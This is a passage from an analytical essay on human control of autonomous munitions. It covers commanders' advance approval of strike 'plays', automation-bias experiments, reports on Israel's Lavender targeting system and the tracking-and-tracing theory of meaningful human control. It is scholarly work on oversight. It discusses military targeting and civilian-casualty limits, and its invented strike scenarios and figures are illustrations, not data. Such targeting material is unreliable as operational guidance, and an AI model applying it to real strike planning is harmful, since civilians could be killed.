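An article in War on the Rocks (2026) comes closer to criticizing approval in advance. It describes ordinary automation bias as a commander seeing several plausible targets and giving the system's recommendation too much weight. Its greater concern is workflows that narrow the options "long before a commander is aware a choice has been made", and it blames institutions that reward speed and apparent certainty.

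That criticism applies well to a library of plays. If the library offers three ways to attack launchers in a village and no play for watching them until they leave, a busy commander may never think of waiting. At the Geneva talks, Bangladesh raised a similar objection to indirect control. Neither that objection nor the article shows how often commanders approve plans without judging them.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

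The best-known account of rubber-stamping comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, Abraham (2024) reported that the army had used an AI system to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination. According to Common Dreams, he spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers who had been directly involved in using AI to generate targets.

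According to the investigation, as excerpted in Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to examine the raw intelligence or check thoroughly why the system had picked someone. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. The investigation put Lavender's error rate at 10 percent (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). Checking the target's sex would miss many of those errors, because a man whom Lavender had wrongly marked would pass.

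The Israeli military denied that machines were deciding, saying that the data were only advisory and that people still made the key decisions. In a response that The Conversation quotes, it said analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. But that is a requirement, and the sources were describing what analysts did in practice. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) found the two accounts "at least partially consonant".

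In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cast doubt on the 20-second figure, writing that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide on a strike were "likely incorrect". Citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, they say that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had accepted. They make the point in a footnote and do not set out the evidence.

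Lavender is not a direct precedent for the example play, because Israeli officers were approving individual people as targets. But both accounts include a decision made before anyone looked at a particular target. In the +972 account, the army approved the use of the lists in general, and the individual checks then shrank to almost nothing. In the later account, commanders chose how much confidence was enough. That choice resembles choosing a setting in a play, and a careful review of each name would not have corrected a bad one.

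Commanders also set limits on civilian deaths in advance. A former legal adviser to the Israeli military told the NZ Herald that in 2014 the military accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli human rights group that collects soldiers' testimony, said the figure had risen to about 15 for a low-level militant. The military says its assessments follow the law of armed conflict. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* reports that, according to Israeli military data, civilians made up 83 percent of the Palestinians Israel's forces had killed by May 2025. Either careless checks or careful checks under permissive limits could produce that figure, so it does not show how officers approved the strikes.

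### What experiments with civilians found

Researchers have tested whether people accept bad advice from machines. The largest experiment, reported in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), involved 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each participant looked at ten partly hidden aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to say whether each was friendly or hostile. In most trials a human analyst or an AI system then gave an opinion, which could be wrong, and the participant could switch answers.

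Participants switched in 23 percent of the trials with advice. When the advice came from an AI system, the chance of switching was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. Switching is only a rough measure of automation bias, though, because much of the advice was correct and people were right to take it.

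Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, made checking much harder. Participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed at random with this identification, which the participant could change before choosing whether to fire a missile. The instructions included a reminder that mistakes could kill children.

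| Result when the robot disagreed | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Participant reversed the identification | 58.3 percent | 67.3 percent |
| Participant reversed the decision whether to kill | 61.9 percent | 66.7 percent |
| Accuracy before the robot's advice (all trials) | 72.1 percent | 65.0 percent |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8 percent | 41.3 percent |

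The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, but they did not know that its answers were random, and nobody told them whether earlier answers had been right. In the laboratory, people who switched to the robot's answer had initially been 49 percent confident on average, compared with 66 percent for those who kept their own. It was not foolish for someone who could hardly remember the symbol to defer to a robot that seemed competent. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people defer when they cannot check, which is the situation the rubber-stamp argument describes. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military procedures for detecting threats.

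### What experiments with military participants found

Newer experiments with military participants give the rubber-stamp argument less support. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 civilians of similar age and education from the nine-country experiment. In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for civilians.

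Those percentages also count trials in which the AI system was right. When it was wrong, the chance of being misled was about 8 percent for a cadet and 18 percent for a civilian, as estimated with a statistical model. The difference may come from training, but the experiment cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task from the start, with 77 percent correct during practice against 52 percent for the civilians, though the model adjusts for this.

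Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. This figure probably overstates their distrust of AI, because it seems to include trials in which the cadet already agreed with the AI system and had no reason to switch. The 236 cadets each did five easier trials, and about 44 percent of trials came with AI advice, which makes roughly 519 trials. Kahn and colleagues count 516, which is nearly all of them.

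Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or machine, had supposedly undergone extensive testing. That is sensible, but it could be a weakness with plays, because a play from an official library comes with the same assurance. A commander may be less careful as a result, even if the testers never saw a valley full of pipe trucks.

The most realistic test used a replica of a real targeting system. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in July in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine's advice, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky, who conducted the study with two colleagues, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary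 Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. More detailed information closed the gap. He found no evidence of automation bias and complains that scholars often assume it without proof, though he warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

The result counts against the claim that soldiers simply obey computers, but officers can also rubber-stamp proposals from other people. If they approve most of what trusted colleagues send them, they may examine a machine's proposals more closely and still miss faults in a colleague's. Human planners write the example play and human reviewers put it in the library, so this evidence suggests that a commander might question the play less than a list of targets from Lavender.

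In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of advice on military ethical dilemmas, participants often doubted that a robot understood morality. One wrote, "He only sees the end goal." No participant with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly. These responses are weak evidence that participants judged independently, because people who defer to a machine may not notice or want to admit it.

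None of these experiments tests the approval of plays. In the aircraft and drone tasks, participants judged one object at a time, and in the Israeli experiments they judged proposed strikes. They did not set limits on targets that had not yet been found, trace a fault in a target profile, or approve the same plan repeatedly. A useful experiment would give officers plays with hidden faults and vary how many sound plays they had approved before.

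### Twenty minutes for four strikes

Defenders of plays can use the Lavender story to support their case. If the commander of the example play spends 20 minutes on it, and it permits at most four engagements, that is five minutes for each, or 15 times as long as the reported 20 seconds. One officer reviewing 10,000 names would need about 56 hours at 20 seconds each, and 833 hours at five minutes each. An army with thousands of targets to review is likely to hurry, but it would not need to if it were approving only a handful of plays.

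The commander can also use the time better, because sending a plan back before launch loses little, while an operator who hesitates over a launcher on the screen may lose the target. People in the aircraft experiments had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each aircraft, so their errors do not show what an officer with 20 minutes would miss. Perry World House describes a similar hope for AI tools, that ideally the system handles technical and tactical details while people spend more time on larger choices, such as complying with the law of war.

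A calculation shows how much a good review might achieve. In the invented valley with 5 launchers and 60 other trucks, the munitions make an average of 4.5 correct declarations and 1.2 false ones. Suppose the commander moves the boundary to exclude a truck park that holds 40 of the trucks and has no launchers near it. Suppose instead that the commander changes nothing, but an operator glances at each match and rejects half the false ones and none of the correct ones.

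| Invented case | False declarations left | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Commander signs without looking | 1.2 | 21 percent |
| Operator glances at each match | 0.6 | 12 percent |
| Commander excludes the truck park | 0.4 | 8 percent |
| Both | 0.2 | 4 percent |

In this case, careful approval in advance prevents more mistakes than a hurried look at every target, but only because the danger was concentrated in a place the commander could find on a map. If the 60 trucks were spread evenly along the roads, a smaller boundary would exclude launchers and other trucks in about the same proportion, and the share of wrong declarations would stay near 21 percent. Someone would then have to look at each truck to see the drainpipes.

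The figure of five minutes per strike is also partly misleading. The commander spends no time on any particular launcher, because nobody has found one yet. Dividing the 20 minutes by the 65 vehicles that the munitions must tell apart gives about 18 seconds each, slightly less than the reported Lavender check. That comparison is no fairer, since Lavender presumably also assessed many people it never marked. A long review is good evidence that the commander thought about the valley, the profile and the timing, but it is not evidence that the truck a munition finds at 07:12 is a launcher.

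### Approval by habit

Commanders probably won't keep spending 20 minutes on a play they know well. The first approval of the example play may involve a lawyer and an argument about the boundary, but by the fortieth the commander may look only at the map. If one play in 50 contained a serious fault, an officer who reviewed 20 plays would have a 67 percent chance of seeing no serious faults, so most officers would learn from experience that checking finds nothing.

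Research on automation gives some reason to expect rubber-stamping. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Patriot crews had also learned to trust their system. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI system kept making its errors after they stopped using it. A commander who has used a library's standard 500 m exclusion for months might likewise enter 500 m from memory for a hospital that needs more.

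A high volume of plays would have the same effect. A commander who spends 20 minutes on each play can approve at most 30 in a ten-hour day, even if they do nothing else. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper's statement in March that humans will always decide what to shoot, while AI can turn work that took hours or days into seconds. If staff can prepare a play in seconds, the commander's 20-minute review becomes the slowest step, and everyone waiting for it will want it shortened. The paper also describes a demonstration in which 20 people using the Maven targeting system did what had required 2,000 in 2003. A smaller staff has fewer people who might notice a misplaced boundary.

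The Australian Army Research Centre also describes the worry that people take less care when they can blame a tool for what goes wrong. A commander can similarly blame the library, the reviewers, or the operator who failed to abort.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for themselves before they see a machine's recommendation. For a play, the commander could sketch a boundary and write down the main dangers before opening the recommended version, then explain any differences between the two. Their evidence comes from an experiment on planning healthy meals, so the method may not work as well in a headquarters under pressure.

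### Signs of real judgment

An inspector cannot see whether a commander thought about a play, but can look for traces that thinking usually leaves.

Refusals and amendments are the easiest signs of judgment to count, but the counts can mislead. A commander who changes nothing in 200 plays may still be exercising judgment, because experienced planners learn from earlier refusals what the commander will reject and stop submitting it. A high refusal rate can come from dislike of the software or a wish to avoid blame, and a commander may shorten every window by five minutes just to look attentive. Inspectors would learn more by asking what prompted each change. Moving the boundary because the 05:30 imagery shows pipe trucks is better evidence of judgment than ten changes made without a reason.

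Refusing a lawful play can be a particularly good sign that approval is not a rubber stamp. Shereshevsky points out that the law permits but does not require attacks on lawful targets, and that forces often hold back for moral or practical reasons. He contrasts a traditional process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that could produce 50 in a day. An approver who asks only whether a play is lawful may approve far more destruction than the war requires. But a commander may also reject a lawful play merely to save munitions for later that day.

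The time a commander spends reviewing a play is useful evidence mostly when it is very short. Nobody can read a map, a target profile and a traffic report in 20 seconds, but a commander who studied the same valley the night before may need only two minutes. A long review can still end in a mistaken strike. On 29 August 2021, American forces who believed a white Toyota carried a bomb killed ten civilians, seven of them children, in a drone strike in Kabul. *Out of three or four in a room* notes that the intelligence, which a military investigation suggested had been wrongly interpreted, included eight hours of drone video. A computer's log of review time is even weaker evidence, because it includes time the officer spends on other things, such as answering the phone.

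To check a play properly, a commander needs to be able to open the underlying imagery, the test results and the count of other trucks as well as the summary. A log can show whether the commander opened them. But a commander may open a file without understanding it, and the file may leave out the image that matters. In the Israeli experiments, more detail made participants as willing to rely on software as on human officers, and the abstract of *Black Box Warfare* describes their evaluations as more thoughtful. In a real headquarters, the same detail could also make a bad recommendation more persuasive.

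An inspector could also ask the commander how the play might go wrong. For the example play, a good answer would mention trucks carrying drainpipes, a crew that surrenders beside its launcher, and what the munitions do if jamming cuts the link. Officers could memorize that list from a training card, but they would find it harder to recite details specific to the valley and the morning, such as which road the farm workers will use at 07:15 and whether any launcher is likely to be near it.

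The most direct test of whether a commander is really checking plays is to plant a faulty one. A trusted staff officer submits a play with a known fault, such as imagery from the wrong day or a boundary that includes the truck park, and sees whether the commander notices. The experiments with wrong advice used the same idea for single aircraft. Software must prevent a planted play from reaching a weapon, even if everyone forgets that it is a test. Officers who expect tests may also learn to spot the testers' favorite faults and miss others, or start rejecting good plays out of suspicion. Planted plays are safer in an exercise, but people there know that nobody will die, so they may not review plays as they would in combat.

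Testers can learn little about one officer from a few tests. An officer who misses one fault in five still has about an even chance of passing three tests in a row. To be 95 percent confident that an officer catches at least nine faults in ten, testers would need the officer to catch the faults in all of 29 planted plays, far more than they could hide in one person's normal work. They could give ten approvers three tests each, but the combined result would describe the headquarters as a whole and could conceal one officer who approves every play.

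## The tracking and tracing conditions for human control

A commander may study the example play for 20 minutes and still have little control over what the munitions do at 07:12. The commander's thinking affects that strike only if the munitions respond to what the commander cares about. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) base a theory of control on this connection between human reasons and machine behavior. They hold that an autonomous system is under meaningful human control only if it meets two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

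### From free will to weapons

The theory comes from the philosophical debate about free will. Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible for their actions even if ordinary causes fully explain those actions. In 1998 the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that responsibility depends on the mechanism behind an action, roughly the process that led the person to act.

The mechanism behind a person's action must respond to reasons, meaning that across a wide enough range of circumstances it leads the person to recognize strong reasons for or against an action and behave accordingly. An agoraphobic man may see someone in the street who needs rescuing and know that he should help, but his phobia prevents him from leaving the house, which excuses him. The mechanism must also be the person's own, which rules out brainwashing and subliminal persuasion. However, people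 can own a bad mechanism. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin for the result, because they chose to use it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea of a mechanism to machines. When a commander acts through munitions, the mechanism includes the munitions, the interface and the people who operate them. The requirement to respond to reasons becomes the tracking condition, and the requirement to own the mechanism becomes the tracing condition.

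Tracking requires a decision-making system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and equipment separate people from the effects. The system must also respond to the relevant facts, because a commander's wish to spare children has no effect on a munition that cannot detect them.

The term "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a viewer sees Roger Federer reach match point in a Wimbledon final and goes to make coffee. Rain interrupts the match, and the channel shows the end of last year's final, which Federer also won. The viewer returns, takes the replay for the live match, sees him win and switches off. If Federer later wins the real match as well, the viewer's belief is true and reasonable, but it isn't knowledge, because the viewer would have believed the same thing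 if Federer had lost. By the equivalent test, a weapon system tracks the presence of children near a target if it would register them when they were there and would not when they weren't.

A good record therefore does not prove tracking. The 2018 paper describes software that seemed to tell wolves from huskies in photographs but was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. If the example munitions had learned from images in which every launcher stood among trees, they might hit launcher after launcher in an orchard and then strike a pipe truck parked under the trees.

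Tracing requires at least one person among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

### Why nobody has to act at the last moment

A drunk driver who causes a crash may be unable to control the car. We still blame the driver, because the crash traces back to the decision to drink before driving. Similarly, a commander who cannot stop a strike at 07:15 may have had all the control that matters at 06:00, when choosing what the munitions would do if the link failed.

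The law professor Mary Ellen O'Connell and the philosopher Peter Asaro argue that a person must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Roorda argues instead that commanders keep control if they properly follow targeting procedures such as NATO's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda on timing, because they hold that moral control does not require a person to be close to the effect in space or time. But they reject his apparent assumption that existing procedures are enough, because a commander can follow every procedure and still misjudge the weapon.

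Being close to the effect doesn't guarantee control either. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* calls the usual requirement of an operator in the kill chain too loose, because operators often have little time and incomplete information, and are prone to automation bias. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that the theory bases control mainly on how well a system's behavior aligns with its controllers' reasons, and less on causal links such as a hand on a switch.

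Whether a system meets the tracking condition depends partly on its surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might remain under meaningful control if planners gave it a separate lane. Similarly, munitions that cannot recognize a school bus might satisfy the tracking condition over desert that no bus can reach.

### Whose reasons the play tracks

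The tracking condition specifies only that the reasons that count must be human. They could belong to operators, designers, legislators or others. As *Human-controllable AI* (2025) points out, the condition imposes a normative demand, so somebody has to decide which principles and values the system should reflect.

In the example play, the writers want the munitions to hit launchers and ignore decoys. The commander wants the launchers destroyed before they fire on a convoy due at 07:00. The operator, who may have newer information, might want to wait until a car has driven off. The law of war, which reflects the reasons of the governments that agreed to it, protects surrendering crews and forbids excessive harm to civilians.

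These reasons can conflict. Legal limits should come first, because neither a writer nor a commander can authorize what the law forbids. Within those limits, the commander's reasons should normally outweigh the writers', because the commander knows what the attack is for. An operator's reason to hold fire deserves more weight than a reason to widen the attack, and widening it would need a new approval.

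The table tests the munitions on their own, without help from the operator.

| Invented change before a strike | Whose reasons it affects | What the munitions do |
|---|---|---|
| The launcher drives to within 500 m of a listed site | The commander's and the law's | Hold fire |
| The window closes at 07:30 | The commander's | Hold fire |
| The convoy passes safely | The commander's | Strike |
| The launcher's crew climbs down with raised hands | The law's and the commander's | Strike, unless the writers programmed an exception |
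| A school bus parks beside the launcher | The law's and the commander's | Strike, unless the writers programmed an exception |

The munitions respond to the first two changes because someone encoded the reason for each as a setting. They do not respond to the third, because no setting represents the purpose of the attack. Any exception for surrender or buses would still depend on what the sensors can detect.

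Suppose the bus parks at 07:10 beside a launcher 2 km from both listed sites, and a munition strikes at 07:12. The munition has followed its instructions exactly, because the target matches the profile, the strike is inside the boundary and the window, and it is only the second of four. The play still fails tracking, because the munition would have struck whether or not the bus was there. It would also have failed tracking if the bus had happened to leave at 07:11 and nobody on it had died.

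An operator can repair this failure because the theory applies to the whole system, including its people. If the operator sees the bus and aborts, the system has responded to it. The operator can do this only if a picture arrives in time and the link holds. If jamming cuts the link at 07:05, the play may meet the tracking condition at 07:04 and fail it at 07:06.

The tracking condition must also specify whether a system should follow what people believe or what is true. Veluwenkamp (2022) distinguishes motivating reasons, which are the mental states that lead someone to act, from normative reasons, which are facts that count for or against the action. A woman who takes an umbrella because she wrongly expects rain has a motivating reason but no normative one. He argues that tracking must concern normative reasons, because people under hypnosis or driven by addiction also act on beliefs and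 desires. If the commander mistakes a pipe truck in the orchard for a launcher, munitions that follow this belief perfectly will destroy the truck.

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, objects that it can be unacceptable for a system to track only good reasons. His example is a gambler who tells a self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but it is doubtful that the car should refuse. The objection is weaker for weapons, because a munition that refuses to act on a commander's mistake does not interfere with anyone's private life.

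Veluwenkamp's distinction also changes the verdict on a case in the 2018 paper. To gain an advantage, a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the law of war. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say this attack satisfies both tracking and tracing, since the weapon does what the commander wants and the commander is plainly to blame. They conclude that meaningful human control is necessary but not sufficient for acceptable behavior. If tracking concerns normative reasons, the attack does not satisfy it, because the weapon does not respond to facts that count decisively against striking. That seems a better use of the word "meaningful", but it makes tracking harder to apply, since inspectors would have to decide what was right before they could determine who was in control.

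### Whether people can pool what they know

In the example play, the software's author knows the munitions' error rates, and an intelligence analyst knows roughly how many launchers and other trucks are in the valley. Unless someone combines these figures, nobody will know that about one match in five will be wrong, even though the organization has all the numbers needed to calculate it.

Pooled knowledge of this kind does not satisfy tracing, which requires at least one person who both understands the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use. The 2018 paper describes programmers who know the limits but assume that commanders are responsible for the weapon's use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Because no one in this case meets both requirements, the paper finds a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible.

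No pilot understands every part of an airliner, so the strict rule may seem unrealistic. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that pilots must rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. Pilots have a duty to check beforehand that the aircraft will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make this check possible. If a pilot checks properly and a hidden fault causes a crash, responsibility traces back to whoever left the fault there.

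For the play, this means that people can pass knowledge to one another, but someone must have it before launch. The commander does not need to understand how the software recognizes shapes. Being told in the summary that one match in five is likely to be wrong in this valley would be more useful than an explanation of machine learning. If the author or the library's reviewer left the error rate out, responsibility would trace back at least partly to them.

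The demands on the approver are still heavy. The 2018 paper cites Saxon's list of what a general would have to consider, including the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that place, whether staff could deactivate it, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can assess all this just because a procedure requires it. They also warn that reliance on computers can weaken people's sense of responsibility.

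A careless signature might satisfy the tracing condition as worded, because a commander who could have opened the test results but never did was still "in the position to understand" them. Elsewhere, though, the paper says that a system may be outside meaningful control if commanders do not actually perceive its actions as theirs. Reading the condition leniently makes sense for assigning blame, because people who neglect to find out can still be at fault. But tracing is also supposed to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm, and a commander who never opened the test results cannot do that.

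Kozlovski adds that the theory leaves "understand" vague so that it can fit different technologies. He distinguishes three kinds of responsibility. Accountability means being a fair target for blame, answerability means being able to explain or justify what happened, and attributability means that the decision expressed the person's own values. In one case he discusses, a manager follows the advice of a hiring tool without knowing that it is biased, and nobody can inspect the tool's reasoning. The manager seems responsible in none of these ways. The approver of the example play can explain why the boundary is where it is, but perhaps not why a munition chose one truck over another. So tracing may succeed for the approval but fail for a particular strike.

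### From immediate to distant reasons

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, order reasons by how closely they influence a system's behavior. Immediate intentions, such as a driver's intention to brake now, are the closest. Plans, such as getting home, are more distant, and a society's norms and values are more distant still. Distant reasons are usually more complex and affect behavior through nearer ones. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* applies this ordering to an operator's intention to reassign a decision and the more distant plan to rescue every victim.

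Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give a sample policy with two rules:

1. Respond to a nearer reason only if it does not conflict with a more distant one.
2. Among the reasons that pass this test, respond to the nearest.

They illustrate the policy with a woman driving her car through fog. The car follows her steering until it detects a wreck ahead, then swerves, because her plan to get home safely outranks her intention to go straight. Other policies could give the driver more freedom.

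In the example play, the nearest reason is to strike the object that matches the profile. The commander's plan to protect the convoy is a more distant reason, and the law's protection of civilians is more distant still. Under the sample policy, the munition would hold fire beside the bus. It would also stop searching for targets once the convoy had passed, if protecting the convoy was the only purpose. The play as written, however, tracks only the nearest reason. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) notes more generally that a system can track near reasons impeccably while failing to track distant ones.

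The scale implies that more automation can sometimes mean more human control. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio discuss a Tesla that crashed into a lorry in 2016 while driving itself. The car responded to the driver's immediate intentions, since it would have braked if he had pressed the pedal. But it did not track his intention to arrive alive, because it did not detect the lorry or respond safely when he failed to act. Likewise, munitions that could reliably recognize a surrendering crew would track more of the relevant reasons than the example munitions do, even though more of the decision would be automated.

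A delay between a decision and the machine's response can matter to a commander even when it does not change how the scale ranks the reasons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out that a rover on Mars may obey an instruction to steer around a crater about 14 minutes after somebody on Earth decides to give it, without any change in that ranking. The crater will still be there after 14 minutes, but a family's car may have arrived beside a launcher in that time, and the scale does not show whether the commander's reasons still fit the facts.

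### Four properties for engineers

Engineers need something more concrete than a requirement to respond to reasons. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes four properties. Its examples are automated cars and AI-based hiring, but all four properties apply readily to a play.

The system should have an explicitly defined domain of morally loaded situations in which it ought to operate, and the machine should stay within that domain. Engineers already define the conditions in which a self-driving car can operate, such as certain roads and weather. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would also define the conditions in which it ought to operate. Similarly, a person can injure someone with a hammer but ought to use it on nails. In the example play, the 20 km² boundary limits where the munitions may fly, and a moral domain might also exclude the hour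 when children travel to school.

People and machines should have compatible representations of the situation. The commander thinks of a launcher as a weapon with a crew and a purpose, whereas the munition represents it as a pattern of shapes and heat. The two representations need not be identical, but the commander should know that a truck carrying pipes can match that pattern.

A person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. It would be unfair to hold an operator fully responsible for one mistaken strike if their only control is to end the whole play. Designers can correct this mismatch by adding a veto over individual strikes, and commanders can correct it by accepting more of the responsibility themselves.

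Finally, explicit links should connect the machine's actions to those of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. The munitions might record which approval, target profile and settings permitted each strike, and who chose them. A log can preserve these links, but training would have to make the people named in it aware of their responsibility.

### Attempts to measure control

Most attempts to measure the conditions concern cars. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024) gives a simple example of tracking at the level of a maneuver. If the driver wants to change lanes smoothly, the system should change lanes in a way the driver considers smooth. The paper also notes that earlier researchers turned this alignment into a quantitative formula for controlling vehicles.

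A 2025 study by Suryana and colleagues applied both conditions to interviews with 103 Tesla users. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the method revealed gaps between what users expected and what the cars did, and showed that some users followed the rules inconsistently. It showed where control failed but did not produce a score for compliance. Suryana's doctoral dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026), continued this work. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines drivers' behavior with questionnaires and qualitative evidence, partly to learn how objective measures relate to the feeling of being in control.

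Both kinds of evidence are important because people can feel in control when they aren't. A commander who has approved 40 successful plays may feel in control of munitions that would attack even if a school bus were present. Questionnaires would also be harder to interpret for weapons than for cars, because a driver experiences the car's behavior directly, while the person who approves a play may only read a report of the strike.

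Testers could measure more directly how well a munition tracks one fact by using paired scenes. Each pair would show the same launcher in the same place, once alone and once with a school bus beside it. The munition would pass if it struck in the first scene and held fire in the second. If it strikes in 90 percent of the scenes without a bus and holds fire in 90 percent of those with one, and the results are independent, it passes 81 percent of the pairs (0.9 × 0.9). A munition that never fires would never hit the bus, but it would pass none of the pairs because its behavior does not depend on whether the bus is there.

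Such a test covers only the facts its designers thought to vary. It should also include the operator and a realistic link, since the theory concerns the whole system. Even so, it partly addresses the complaint that nobody can measure tracking. Tracing is harder to test, because an officer may recite the weapon's limits and accept responsibility in an interview without having considered either when signing.

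### How much tracking is enough

A score of 81 percent does not settle whether the munitions are under meaningful human control. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) says it is unclear whether the 2018 account treats control as all-or-nothing. The original paper calls its conditions necessary but also says people may need to set a reasonable reliability threshold for each purpose. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio prefer to treat the conditions as criteria that a system can meet to varying degrees.

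A good reason not to fix one threshold for every play is that the risk to civilians also depends on how often they are near the targets. Suppose that when a bus is beside a launcher, the munitions strike anyway one time in ten. If a bus stands beside one launcher in 1,000, about one strike opportunity in 10,000 will end in such a strike. If a bus stands beside one launcher in ten, the figure rises to one in 100. The same munitions might be acceptable where buses are rarely near launchers but indefensible where they often are.

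Because control comes in degrees, plays can also be compared without a threshold. A play that lets the operator veto single strikes tracks more reasons than one that only allows a full abort, if the link and the warning time are the same. But a commander must approve or refuse a play, and a reviewer must accept or reject the weapon. Both decisions require a cutoff, and the theory does not explain how to choose one.

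Sometimes reasons do not identify one right answer. Kozlovski gives the example of an officer deciding how to deal with mutinous soldiers. Several responses may be reasonable, and no calculation will show that one is best. A launcher about to fire on a town from beside an occupied house could present a similar choice. He argues that the scale of reasons cannot solve such cases because it would need a common unit for measuring reasons. This objection is partly mistaken, since Mecacci and Santoni de Sio rank reasons by how closely they influence behavior and do not claim to measure their moral weight. But their ranking still cannot settle a conflict between the people in the house and the people in the town, because both sides' reasons are about equally distant from the behavior.

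Kozlovski suggests that systems might detect such cases and refer them to a person. In the example play, that would work while the munitions had a link to the commander. Once the link failed, the munitions could hold fire, but the commander would have to accept that the launcher might then fire on the town.

### Delegation and dignity

Critics may fear that the theory permits too much delegation because it allows a person to be far from the strike. If the munitions tracked reasons well enough and the commander understood them, the theory would not require any human to look at a target. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio see a similar danger in older engineering ideas of control, which might count people as in control even when they hold "very loose reins" and do not understand how a machine carries out their plans.

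The best reply is that the conditions are hard to meet. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven judged in 2018 that weapons starting attacks without supervision in unstructured surroundings would not be under meaningful human control. They allowed that future weapons might be, if technology and institutions improved and forces limited the weapons to suitable operations. A commander who cites the theory to defend the example play therefore needs more than a signature and has to show how the munitions respond to buses and surrendering crews.

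That reply depends on agreement about which reasons the munitions must track. *An absurdist ethics of AI* criticizes later work on the theory for requiring systems to respond to the "right" reasons without settling what those are. An armed force could choose a short list of reasons, such as the target type and the boundary, and then report excellent tracking. The law of war limits this freedom, because the force could not honestly omit surrender or civilian harm. The law leaves more room for disagreement about purpose, such as whether the munitions must stop once the convoy is safe.

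Some opponents would reject the play even if the munitions tracked every relevant reason. The 2018 paper reports their view that letting a machine control a person's life and death is wrong in principle, however advanced the machine is. A munition might correctly recognize a launcher, detect no civilians and kill the crew in a lawful strike that everyone in the chain understood and accepted responsibility for. On this view, the strike would still violate the crew's dignity because nobody considered those particular people before they died.

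A supporter of the theory can answer that the machine does not control life and death if its behavior faithfully reflects human reasons. Few people think an artillery shell decides whom to kill, though the example munitions, unlike a shell, select where to strike after launch. The disagreement is about whether matching an object to a profile is part of carrying out a human decision or is itself a decision to kill.

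Those who regard selecting a target as a decision to kill will insist that a person judge each target. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not claim to have refuted this view. They call meaningful human control necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good, so on their theory a weapon could meet both the tracking and tracing conditions and still be wrong to use.

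## Who answers for unlawful harm from an approved play

Suppose that at 07:12 one munition in the example play dives on a truck carrying drainpipes and kills the driver and his passenger, both civilians. The truck is inside the boundary, more than 500 m from either listed site, and similar enough to a launcher to match the target profile.

If everyone took feasible precautions and the mistake was reasonable, the strike was lawful, however terrible for the families. It was unlawful if somebody skipped a check they should have made, but even then a court might be unable to convict anyone, because at least five people shaped the strike and none of them chose that truck as the target.

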